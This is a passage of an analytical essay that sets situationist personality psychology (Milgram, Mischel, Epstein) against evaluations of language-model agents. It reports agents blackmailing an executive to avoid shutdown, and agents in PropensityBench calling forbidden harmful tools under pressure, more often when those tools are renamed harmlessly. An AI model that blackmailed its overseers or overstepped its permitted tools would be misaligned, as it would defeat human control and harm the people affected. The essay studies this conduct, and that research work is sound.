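Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. Among those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although 53% of those due to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. Several students on their way to speak on the parable stepped over the man. None of the three kinds of religiosity predicted who would help.

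That last result, which situationists often cite, is weaker than it looks. In a sample of 40, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time. The questionnaires also measured in what way the students were religious, not how compassionate they were. Personality did show in the way they helped. Among the 16 helpers, those who scored low on religion as a search were more likely to persist after the man said he was all right, for instance by insisting on taking him for coffee.

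The interviews afterwards suggest two reasons why hurry had such an effect. Some students saw the man but were too rushed to realize he might need help. Others noticed his condition but were torn because the experimenter was counting on them to be on time, and they arrived at the second building visibly anxious. Darley and Batson describe this as "conflict, rather than callousness". Much like Milgram's participants, these students had to choose between two people with a claim on them.

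### Mischel's low correlations

Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, started a debate among psychologists that lasted more than two decades. Its main evidence was the low correlation between a personality score and behavior, or between behavior in one situation and behavior in another. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton textbook by the personality psychologist David Funder, reports Mischel's claim that this correlation seldom exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40. A correlation of 1 would mean that people keep the same relative positions from one situation to the next, and 0 would mean that their behavior in one doesn't help predict their behavior in the other. In 1928, Hartshorne and May had already found that people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in the next.

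A correlation of 0.3 between a trait and behavior accounts for only 9% of the variance in behavior, since the share of variance is the square of the correlation. That figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 91% is due to situations, to interactions between person and situation, or to chance, so situationists were wrong to infer from it that the situation matters more than the person.

A low correlation also does not require people's behavior to vary wildly. Funder points out that almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. A trait in this sense is a person's position relative to others, which can stay the same even when a change of situation greatly alters everyone's behavior.

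### Epstein on averages

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. One punctual morning is poor evidence of conscientiousness, just as one exam question is poor evidence of mathematical ability. If researchers average many acts, the peculiarities of each occasion tend to cancel out.

Suppose that researchers score a group of students on conscientious behavior in twenty situations, such as returning a library book or arriving for class, and that the scores in any two situations correlate at 0.3. If the variance of each score is 1, then 0.3 of it comes from what a student carries into every situation and 0.7 is specific to the one at hand. Now the researchers average ten of the situations. The common part is still 0.3, but the specific part shrinks to a tenth of its size, 0.07. The correlation between this average and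 the average of the other ten situations is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 0.81.

The same students who looked inconsistent from one situation to the next are highly consistent when that same behavior is averaged across situations. The calculation that shows this uses Mischel's figure of 0.3.

Averaging helps much less in predicting a single new act. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten situations correlates with behavior in an eleventh at 0.3 / √0.37, or about 0.49, and even an average over an unlimited number of situations would not exceed 0.55. Epstein's reply therefore justifies using broad traits to describe how someone behaves in the long run, which is usually what an employer or a prospective roommate wants to know, but the problem Mischel raised remains for anyone trying to predict one disastrous act on a particular day.

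Epstein's argument also applied to the experiments that situationists relied on. If behavior depends so heavily on the details of a situation, a result from only one situation may not hold in a slightly different one, even if it is statistically significant. This criticism applies to the seminary study, which used one alley and one victim, but it applies much less to Milgram's program because he ran so many versions of his experiment.

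### How large are the famous situational effects?

Funder and Daniel Ozer questioned whether a correlation of 0.4 is small. Social psychologists usually reported whether a change of situation had a significant effect, but not its size as a correlation, so their results were hard to compare with those for traits. In 1983 Funder and Ozer converted the results of some classic experiments to correlations. In Milgram's experiments, the isolation of the victim correlated with obedience at 0.42 and the closeness of the authority figure at 0.36. The chapter's table also gives 0.39 for the effect of hurry on helping and 0.38 for the effect of the number of bystanders, ignoring the minus signs. These are about the size of the correlations that Mischel had considered too small to matter. A later review of social psychology experiments in general put the typical situational effect at only 0.21.

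A correlation of 0.40 raises the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction from 50%, the rate for guessing, to 70%. That would help a company choose whom to put through an expensive training program, but it could not guarantee that a particular person will never do something.

One weakness of the comparison is that the size of a situational effect depends on which situations the researcher compares. With the counts in the table above, comparing the 1963 version with the version in which participants held the learner's hand to the plate gives a correlation of 0.35. Comparing the two extremes, where someone else pressed the switch and where the participant chose the level, gives 0.90. Correlations for traits similarly depend on how much the people in the sample vary. Funder and Ozer's figures are enough to refute the claim that famous experiments had shown situations to have far larger effects than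 traits, but they don't set an upper limit on the effect a situation can have.

Traits and situations can also explain separate parts of the variance in behavior. If a trait and a feature of the situation are uncorrelated, and each correlates with an act at 0.4, each accounts for 16% of the variance. Psychologists on both sides began to look for a pattern in the 68% left unexplained.

### If-then profiles

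Mischel himself found one part of the pattern in the summer-camp study described in the previous section. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) accept that averaging reveals real differences between people, but object that it discards information. They compare it to studying climate, where it is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather.

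Observers at the camp watched children aged 7 to 13 in five kinds of situation over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The researchers then expressed each child's behavior in each situation relative to the norm for that situation, which removed the effect the situation had on everybody. If the remaining ups and downs in a child's profile were noise, they should have looked different each time, so the researchers split the observations into two sets and compared the profiles.

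The average correlation between a child's two profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another child was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. These results are direct evidence for the interaction term i in the formula from the previous section, at least for aggression and compliance. The evidence for helpful talk is weak.

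A study of 63 students at Carleton College found something similar for conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent behaved no more uniformly across situations than those who considered themselves inconsistent. But their pattern of behavior, diligent in some situations and careless in others, repeated itself with a correlation of nearly 0.5, while the other group's pattern hardly repeated at all. The first group may have been right that they were consistent, but in a different way from the one researchers had been looking for.

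### Strong and weak situations

Personality also shows more in some situations than in others. Psychologists call a situation strong if nearly everyone behaves alike in it, for instance because a firm norm applies, and weak if people's behavior varies freely. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* illustrates this with aggression. Almost nobody lashes out without provocation, and many people do when the provocation is extreme, so neither case separates aggressive people from peaceful ones very well.

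By this standard, Milgram's 1963 experiment was not an especially strong situation. Its participants split 26 to 14, which left a good deal of room for individual differences. The strong situations were at the two ends of the table, where 37 of 40 participants went to 450 volts and where only one did. A strong situation may still reveal something about the rare person who acts differently from the rest. The one participant who chose 450 volts without orders provided better evidence about himself than any of the 37 did, because hardly anybody else made the same choice without orders.

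### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson went further and made variation part of the definition of a trait. He had people carry a device for a few weeks and rate, several times a day, how outgoing, agreeable or conscientious they were being at that moment. Whole trait theory, which grew out of this work, defines a trait as the whole distribution of these momentary states. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* explains that this includes both a person's average and how much they vary around it. According to *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, Fleeson found that both were stable characteristics of a person.

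How much a person's behavior varies matters most for extreme acts. Suppose two people both average 3 on a 1-to-7 scale of aggressiveness, and their behavior follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the first person and 1.5 for the second. The first will exceed 6 about once in 740 moments and the second about once in 44. A questionnaire that recorded only averages would give them the same score.

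Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier findings that differences between people account for only 18 to 33% of the variance in personality states. That share is also the expected correlation between people's scores at two random moments, so after decades of better measurement the figure is still close to Mischel's 0.3. Both sides of the debate had mostly agreed on the number but disagreed about what it implied.

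Bauditz and colleagues also separate the situations people encounter from how they interpret them. One driver in a traffic jam may feel trapped while another enjoys the music. They studied 189 people in standardized online discussions and 1,596 in daily life, and concluded that interpretation is a main source of the link between situations and behavior. Some of the hurried seminarians fit this account, because they had not seen the man in the doorway as someone who needed their help. The dispute over Milgram also centers on interpretation, because a participant who thought the shocks were fake faced a very different choice from one who thought he might be killing somebody.

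### Replications and the question of belief

Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts to spare participants the worst of the distress. According to Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment*, about 70% obeyed, which the site calls comparable to Milgram's result. But Milgram measured how many people went to 450 volts. Everyone who goes that far must first pass 150, so at most about 70% of Burger's participants would have done so. The replication therefore shows only that most people will still obey up to 150 volts.

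The psychologist Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, has raised a more basic doubt about whether participants believed the set-up was real. With three colleagues, she analyzed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' shock levels with how firmly they believed the learner was in pain. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed it gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) adds that in 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying they had believed the learner was not really being harmed. Perry concludes that people used common sense to judge whether the set-up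 was genuine and acted on that judgment.

Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 18 to 5 in that direction only about once in 190 attempts, so the association is probably real, but its cause is less clear. As researchers who reanalyzed the experiments explain in Scientific American, Milgram told participants that the shocks were fake before asking whether they had believed in them. Men who had gone to 450 volts then had a strong motive to remember having doubts, while men who had refused had a motive to remember being convinced. The researchers found the evidence strongly against the idea that people obeyed because they disbelieved. Milgram's own data also count against this idea, since participants in the 1963 experiment rated the painfulness of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Disbelief probably raised the obedience rate by an amount nobody can now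 determine, but it is unlikely to account for most of the obedience.

Archival tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, as Haslam and colleagues note, so some participants resisted more pressure than the published design describes. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, draws on historical research to argue that Milgram refined the procedure to obtain high compliance and edited his film to play down resistance. But at least one feature of the 1963 version, the learner's pounding on the wall, made obedience less likely. In a pilot experiment in which the learner gave no feedback, almost everyone went to 450 volts. Lönnqvist accepts that the studies demonstrate situational influence but objects to treating them as a verdict on human nature.

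### Obedience or shared purpose

Milgram's later explanation has held up less well than his data. In his 1974 book he proposed that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes this account as increasingly unconvincing. The participants' sweating and protests are hard to reconcile with it, as is the effect of moving the learner closer, since people who felt no responsibility should not be affected by where the learner sat.

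Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experiment's scientific purpose and wanted to help it succeed, though they also heard the learner's appeal. With Joanne Smith, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how far each of 15 versions of the experiment would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner, and compared these ratings with the obedience rates. Later experiments give the idea some support. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings*, reports that people were more willing to follow instructions they believed would advance a "hard" science such as neuroscience than a social science.

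However, the ratings came from people who had read descriptions of the versions, and nobody measured identification in Milgram's own participants. Orders also mattered a great deal. When participants could set the shock level themselves, almost none gave high shocks, even though the scientific purpose was the same. A defender of the identification account can answer that this version did not require high shocks, so a helpful participant had no reason to give them. The two sides then disagree about whether people follow an order because it is a command or because they learn from it what the project needs.

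The situational effect is the same size whichever account is right. Obedience was 63% in the version where the learner cried out and 3% in the version where participants chose the shock level themselves. If the two groups of volunteers were alike, then, allowing for sampling error, at least 60% of such people would go to 450 volts in the first version and stop earlier in the second. But 15 of the 40 participants in the first version defied the experimenter despite his prods, and in another version three refused even though someone else was pressing the switch.

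A rough calculation from the counts collected by Haslam and colleagues attributes about 23% of the variance in who went to the end to differences between the 21 versions. If the version had decided everything, each rate would have been either 0 or 100%. The other 77% lies between people who faced the same version, and it includes lasting differences in character, doubts about the shocks, the experimenter's additions to the script, and chance. Milgram's data cannot separate these because each participant took part only once. In terms of the previous section's table of models and situations, he measured the column averages but never filled in a row, so nobody knows whether the men who refused in one version would have refused in the others.

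## How far findings about people apply to language models

Milgram could use each participant only once, because he told them afterwards that the shocks were fake. A language model retains nothing from earlier runs unless someone puts them in its prompt. Researchers can therefore run the same model through every version of an experiment a thousand times and compare its behavior across versions, which Milgram could not do with a person. In that respect models are better subjects than people. But a finding about people applies to AI agents only if the agents resemble people in whatever produced the finding, and they often don't.

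### Obedience and defiance

In Milgram's experiments and the 2025 blackmail study, subjects that almost always behave harmlessly did something harmful in a situation researchers had built. Some subjects in both studies recognized the problem and went ahead anyway.

Milgram's participants did harm because the person in charge told them to continue, while the agent in the blackmail scenario does harm to stop the person in charge from shutting it down. The readiness to obey that made people dangerous in Milgram's experiment would lead an agent to accept its own shutdown. Milgram's 65% obedience rate therefore does not predict how many agents would blackmail, and a model that obeys easily in a Milgram test might be one of the safer ones in the blackmail scenario.

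A defender of the analogy can answer that the agent is under orders too. Its system prompt gave it a goal, but the executive now wants something else, so it has to choose which to follow. The closest parallel in Milgram's experiments is the version in which two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Nearly all the participants stopped at that point, whereas many of the models in the blackmail study went ahead with blackmail.

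The analogy between Milgram's participants and AI agents is stronger if Reicher and Haslam are right that participants continued because they wanted the experiment to succeed. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, repeats their observation that the last of the four prods was the only direct order, and that no participant continued after hearing it. If commitment to a purpose mattered more than obedience, the participants more closely resemble an agent that blackmails to protect its assigned goal, and agents should misbehave more when the system prompt commits them more strongly to the goal. Researchers can test this prediction.

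### Many people, one set of weights

The 65% who obeyed in Milgram's 1963 study is a share of 40 people with different life histories, while the 96% reported for Claude Opus 4 is a share of runs by a single model. Milgram's figure could mean that 26 men would always have obeyed and 14 never would, or that each man had a 65% chance of obeying. For a model given an identical prompt, only the second reading is possible, because every run uses the same weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and so starts from the same dispositions. The runs differ only through chance in how the model generates text.

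Running a model more times makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't add subjects. If researchers run sixteen models 100 times each, they have 1,600 transcripts and at most sixteen subjects.

Models also vary less than people do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote about 2,300 situational judgment tests, short dilemmas in which a user asks which of two actions to take. Ten people chose an action in each test, and each of 25 models answered it 20 times. Where people split about evenly, a single model gave its more common answer over 91% of the time on average. When the researchers pooled one answer each from ten models of different families, the more common answer still had a share above 83%, compared with about 62% expected from ten coin tosses.

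These were requests for advice, so they do not show how uniformly agents act. But if agents' actions are similarly uniform, organizations that use them lose a safeguard that human organizations have without planning it, which is that some people refuse. In a firm whose forty employees resembled Milgram's participants, about fourteen would refuse, while forty copies of one model could all refuse or all comply.

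### Milgram's experiment with models as participants

Pretraining text includes many accounts of Milgram's obedience experiment, so a model might recognize the set-up and repeat the published result, or follow the moral that textbooks draw from it. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, thought their models had almost certainly been trained on descriptions of the experiment, so in addition to running Milgram's procedure, they wrote a new scenario of destructive obedience with different details.

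In the simulation of the original experiment, a GPT-3 model continued a written record of the session, in which a participant with a name such as Ms. Wagner sits at the panel of switches. At each of the 30 shock levels, the model wrote what the participant did next, a second prompt classified this as a shock or a refusal, and a program added the experimenter's response. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the highest level, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's experiment, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Refusals peaked at 300 volts, much as they had in 1963, when the learner begins pounding on the wall at that level.

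A new scenario guards against the model reciting what it has memorized, but the model was still writing about a character. Aher and colleagues were measuring how faithfully models simulate people. Writing a convincing murderer shows that a novelist understands murderers, not that the novelist is inclined to murder. The distinction is less clear for models because, according to Marks and colleagues, the helpful Assistant is also a character the model plays. Even so, Ms. Wagner's behavior is weak evidence of how the Assistant would behave.

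Later models may simulate people less well. In another of the simulations, participants estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. With newer GPT models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, which for aluminum is 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused this. If so, post-training can make the people a model simulates less like real people.

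In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave the simulated teacher a personality. Earlier research on people had found that agreeable and conscientious participants gave stronger shocks, presumably because they were reluctant to spoil the experiment. Models prompted to play a highly agreeable teacher instead quit earlier than the same models with no personality prompt. With GPT-4o, every highly agreeable teacher stopped before 315 volts, while the least agreeable ones rarely stopped at all. Prompted conscientiousness made no significant difference to when the teacher quit. A model can thus reproduce Milgram's overall result without reproducing how personality affected obedience in people. The researchers suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was.

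The study reports results for only three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Other models could not keep to the format, and the researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologizing that it couldn't pretend. Milgram would have counted a participant who declined to go on as disobedient, so leaving out models that decline makes language models as a group look more obedient. Claude may, however, have been objecting to the role-play rather than to the shocks.

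Some language models still obey to the last switch in newer tests. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) were interested in agents that make a long series of decisions under sustained pressure from an authority, and their title gives the result: *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. The gradual increase in shocks may affect models and people for different reasons. By the twentieth switch, a model's context contains nineteen earlier shocks, and a system trained to continue text has some tendency to write a twentieth. People who have given nineteen shocks find it hard to explain why the next one is different.

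### Giving agents a rank

Ordinary seniority is a milder form of authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) set up conversations between two copies of a model in unequal roles, such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous chef. One copy made a request that the other ought to refuse. The requester held the higher rank in half of the conversations and the lower rank in the rest.

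All six models complied more often with superiors than with subordinates, but the differences were small. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from superiors and 5.2% from subordinates. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, at 9.8% and 6.1%, and no rate reached 12%. The odds ratios ranged from about 1.3 to 1.7. By comparison, in Milgram's obedience experiments, the odds of going to 450 volts were roughly six times higher when the learner cried out and the experimenter stayed than when the experimenter left the room.

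The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 judged whether each reply complied, and human checkers disagreed with it in about a fifth of the cases they reviewed. The paper also gives two sets of rates for the same small Qwen model, 8.1% and 11.5% in one place and 5.5% and 7.3% in another. The direction of the gap is more certain because it recurs in all six models. Within model families, larger models had smaller gaps, and the gap vanished for the larger Mistral model.

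In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) quotes Vijjini as saying that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation." If that is right, models have learned from human text a disposition to respond differently by rank, so standing disposition and situational pressure each explain part of the effect. Vijjini and colleagues trace it mainly to pretraining because two kinds of post-training produced similar gaps between ranks, although both could have introduced it. A sentence in the prompt can also override the effect. When the researchers described it to GPT-5 and asked it to show none, its compliance fell to 0.3% or less for both ranks, while the smaller models changed far less.

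Status matters more when models must decide whose judgment to trust. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of models classify the sentiment of texts, introduced them to each other with credentials, and let each revise its answer after seeing the other's. When the models were equally capable, the credentials produced a 35-point gap in how often each deferred to the other. When the models differed in ability, ability outweighed status.

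None of these tests gives the agent a goal that it would have to give up by deferring. They show that models recognize who outranks whom, which a Milgram-style explanation requires, but an agent that defers to seniority should be less inclined to blackmail an executive.

### Smells, noises and morally irrelevant text

Situationists cited trivial circumstances that changed how readily people helped, such as the coin in the phone booth, the smell of cinnamon rolls and the noise of a lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent on models. They collected 60 distractors, half of them short texts and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They put each distractor before an unrelated moral question and recorded how the probabilities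 of the model's answers changed.

The experiments tested Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT models. In dilemmas without a clear right answer, a text distractor moved the probability of a given choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Images moved it by 7 to 17 points. When the right answer was obvious, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts generally made the moral choice less likely, by as much as 30 points in a small Llama model. Pleasant texts tended to make it more likely, but less consistently.

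The 30-point figure compares an unpleasant text with no text at all. Unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with a neutral text, so more than two-thirds of the worst drop came from adding text, whatever its mood. Mood mattered more in other tests. When a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday conduct, unpleasant texts raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points over neutral ones. With longer stories from Reddit, the shifts reached 28 points, but their direction varied across models.

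The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the main text experiments were small, with three or four billion parameters. The effects were smallest for GPT-4.1, the one large model, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results would apply to more powerful models. However, a larger Gemma model was more sensitive than a smaller one, so size alone did not determine sensitivity. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in two of the model families it made the effect larger.

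A Qwen model's written reasoning suggests why the distractor texts have an effect. When the distractor was about an untidy roommate, the reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood, and what someone in that mood would be likely to do. A smell can help predict what someone will do, even though it is irrelevant to what they ought to do. The model seems to have answered the first question when the researchers meant to ask the second. Sreenivasan similarly complained that situationists ignore how subjects interpret their situation.

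Shaw and colleagues recommend managing the contexts in which models work, much as some situationists advise recovering alcoholics to stay away from bars. Developers could separate fact-gathering from the decision, cut prompts down to the core of the case, and take particular care in settings where distress is common, such as counseling. This advice is sensible for a model that answers questions but harder to apply to an agent that reads email. In the blackmail scenario, the agent learned of the shutdown and the executive's secret from the same emails it needed for its work. The distractor study measured answers to dilemmas rather than actions, so it shows that small models' moral judgments are unsteady but does not show that an irrelevant email would lead an agent to commit sabotage.

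### Traits that models claim for themselves

A simple way to look for broad traits in a model would be to give it a personality questionnaire. Post-trained models answer these fairly consistently, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested whether the answers predict behavior. Twelve models completed questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality. They then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user.

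Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

Part of this failure may come from the method. For each model, Han and colleagues looked for links between self-descriptions and behavior across repeated runs with slightly different prompts and settings. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation from which to predict its behavior. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in people. The study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

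Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided the first difficulty by comparing 25 models with one another. They turned questionnaire statements into matching dilemmas, so that a model's claims about itself and its advice concerned the same tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas that divided people. Models that claimed more of a trait than others often did not show more of it. This is a serious problem for questionnaires, because large effects of the situation are compatible with a broad trait only if the ranking of subjects stays stable.

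A model that advises a stranger to be impulsive is not necessarily impulsive itself. But the gap between the models' self-descriptions and their choices is wide enough that a model's assurance that it would never blackmail anyone should count for little. The choices were still stable within single dilemmas, with 91% agreement, though trait words summarized them poorly. This pattern is close to what Doris meant by local traits.

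### One personality prompt in several settings

Assigning a trait through the prompt produces similar results. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) told agents to be high or low in one Big Five trait and had them talk to an agent with no assigned personality. The agents argued over a refund in one setting and jointly ranked artworks to rescue from a fire in another. The table shows how often the two agents reached agreement.

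| Assigned trait | Refund dispute, high | Refund dispute, low | Joint ranking, high | Joint ranking, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Moving from the dispute to the joint task raised the agreement rate by 70 percentage points at both levels of agreeableness, and high agreeableness raised it by 20 points in both settings. A broad trait should have a consistent effect across settings like this, even though the same high-agreeableness prompt led to agreement in 20% of cases in the dispute and 90% in the joint task. Extraversion interacted with the setting, because extraverted agents agreed less often than introverted ones in the dispute but twice as often in the joint task. Every rate is a multiple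 of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations per condition, so the smaller gaps could come from one or two conversations going differently by chance.

The three researchers interpret the variation as adaptation to social goals, consistent with Fleeson's view that a trait is a whole distribution of states. The overall pattern fits this interpretation, but the reversals for extraversion and neuroticism would also fit a model that applies its instructions unevenly. Either way, the personality in this study came from the prompt, so it is part of the situation and disappears when someone edits the prompt.

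The results on self-description and personality prompts are evidence against predicting a model's conduct from words such as "agreeable" or "cautious". They are much weaker evidence about whether training has made a model ready to get around people who block its goal, a tendency the Big Five does not name. The models retrained on insecure code acquired a tendency that reached well beyond programming, which was evident without a questionnaire. None of these tests threatened a model with replacement or took away its route to a goal, so they could not have revealed a disposition that appears only under such pressure. A model could therefore behave inconsistently on every measure of agreeableness and still sabotage its employer whenever someone overruled it.

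## Experiments that vary the pressure on the same model

To find a disposition that appears only under pressure, researchers have to compare the same model's behavior with and without the pressure. The weights are the same, so a difference in the rate of misbehavior comes either from the change in the situation or from chance, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation with enough runs. In the earlier formula, the model's stable level τ cancels out, leaving the effect of the situation and this model's particular response to it.

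As with the fragile glass, an increase in misbehavior under pressure is compatible with both explanations. Knowing which changes raise the rate is more useful. If only threats of replacement raise it, that would suggest a narrower trigger than if every obstacle does, which would point to a broader disposition. If changing the date in the prompt raises the rate as much as a threat does, the model may have no special tendency to protect itself or its goal.

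### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) made this comparison on a large scale. It has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gaining control over other systems). It combines each scenario with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. In every task, the agent has a job to do and two dummy tools. One is safe, and the system prompt forbids the other and describes the damage it would cause. Either tool would finish the job, so the choice between them reflects the agent's propensity rather than its skill.

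The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so fixing the call won't help. After a first round of up to 12 turns, the agent receives a message that increases the pressure and begins another round. This repeats for up to 12 messages. The messages become more urgent and their senders more senior, from automated systems up to executives and board members. In the version with time pressure, the time left before the deadline falls from more than six months to less than an hour. The run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or the messages run out.

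The table shows how often six of the 12 models called the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, and a harmless name for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
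| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Pressure raised the models' average rate of harmful tool use from 18.6% to 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate under pressure, at 79%. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these results.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a clear example of the interaction described earlier. Without pressure, it was among the safest of the 12 models and safer than o4-mini. Under pressure, it called the harmful tool almost five times as often as o4-mini did. A company that chose between the two after testing them only without pressure would have picked the one that is less safe under pressure.

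However, the comparison overstates the effect of pressure. The score without pressure counts harmful calls in the first round only, while the score with pressure counts them in any of 13 rounds. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of calling the harmful tool in each round, and the messages made no difference, it would call the tool in about 25% of tasks, more than the 10.5% it reached. The rounds are surely not independent, because some scenarios are more likely than others to lead to a harmful call, but the extra rounds alone could account for a rise as small as o3's. About 45% of the o4-mini tasks that ended in a harmful call ended before the first pressure message.

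The evidence is much stronger for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It called the harmful tool in about 4% of tasks in the first round and in a further 27% in the next round, after the first pressure message, even though that round was no longer than the first. The safe tool had also failed more times by then. Runs with neutral reminders instead of pressure messages would show how much of the increase came from the messages and how much from the repeated failures.

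The kind of pressure made little difference on average. Rates ranged from 42.8% when the messages offered the agent power and recognition to 49.0% when they described financial trouble. The rate was 45.3% when the messages threatened the agent itself, lower than for four of the other five kinds. Part of this similarity arises because every run starts with the same round without pressure. Still, if these models had a strong drive to survive, threats to replace them should have stood out. Rates varied more within individual models. GPT-4o called the harmful tool in 55.2% of tasks when the messages suggested that hardly anyone would review its actions, compared with 35.7% when the messages threatened it.

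### What a tool's name does

In another set of runs, Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless name. For example, a tool called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing as before, and the system prompt still forbade it and listed the consequences. Yet o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

All 12 pressure messages roughly doubled o4-mini's odds of a harmful call, and renaming the tool then multiplied those odds by almost eight. The new name added no pressure, such as a deadline or a threat. The original name was evidently much of the reason o4-mini had avoided the tool.

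The result implies that several models judge harm largely by words that sound harmful, and give less weight to a plain description of what will happen. The researchers call this shallow alignment. The prompt had forbidden the function by name, which leaves little room for the defense that the models assumed somebody had approved it, as an employee might on finding an official-sounding function among the company's tools. The effect varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about five points, mainly because it already used the tool in most tasks under its alarming name.

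The sensitivity to names is a reason to distrust low rates as predictors of behavior in real use. A model that avoids a harmful act only when the name reveals the harm has a narrow disposition to refuse. Programmers usually name a function after what it does, not the damage it could do, so the third column of the table may be closer to ordinary software than the second. The benchmark is otherwise far from ordinary use, where safe tools usually work.

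### The comparison with ape language

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already criticized research in this area for lacking proper comparisons. Its paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) likens studies of scheming, meaning an AI's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

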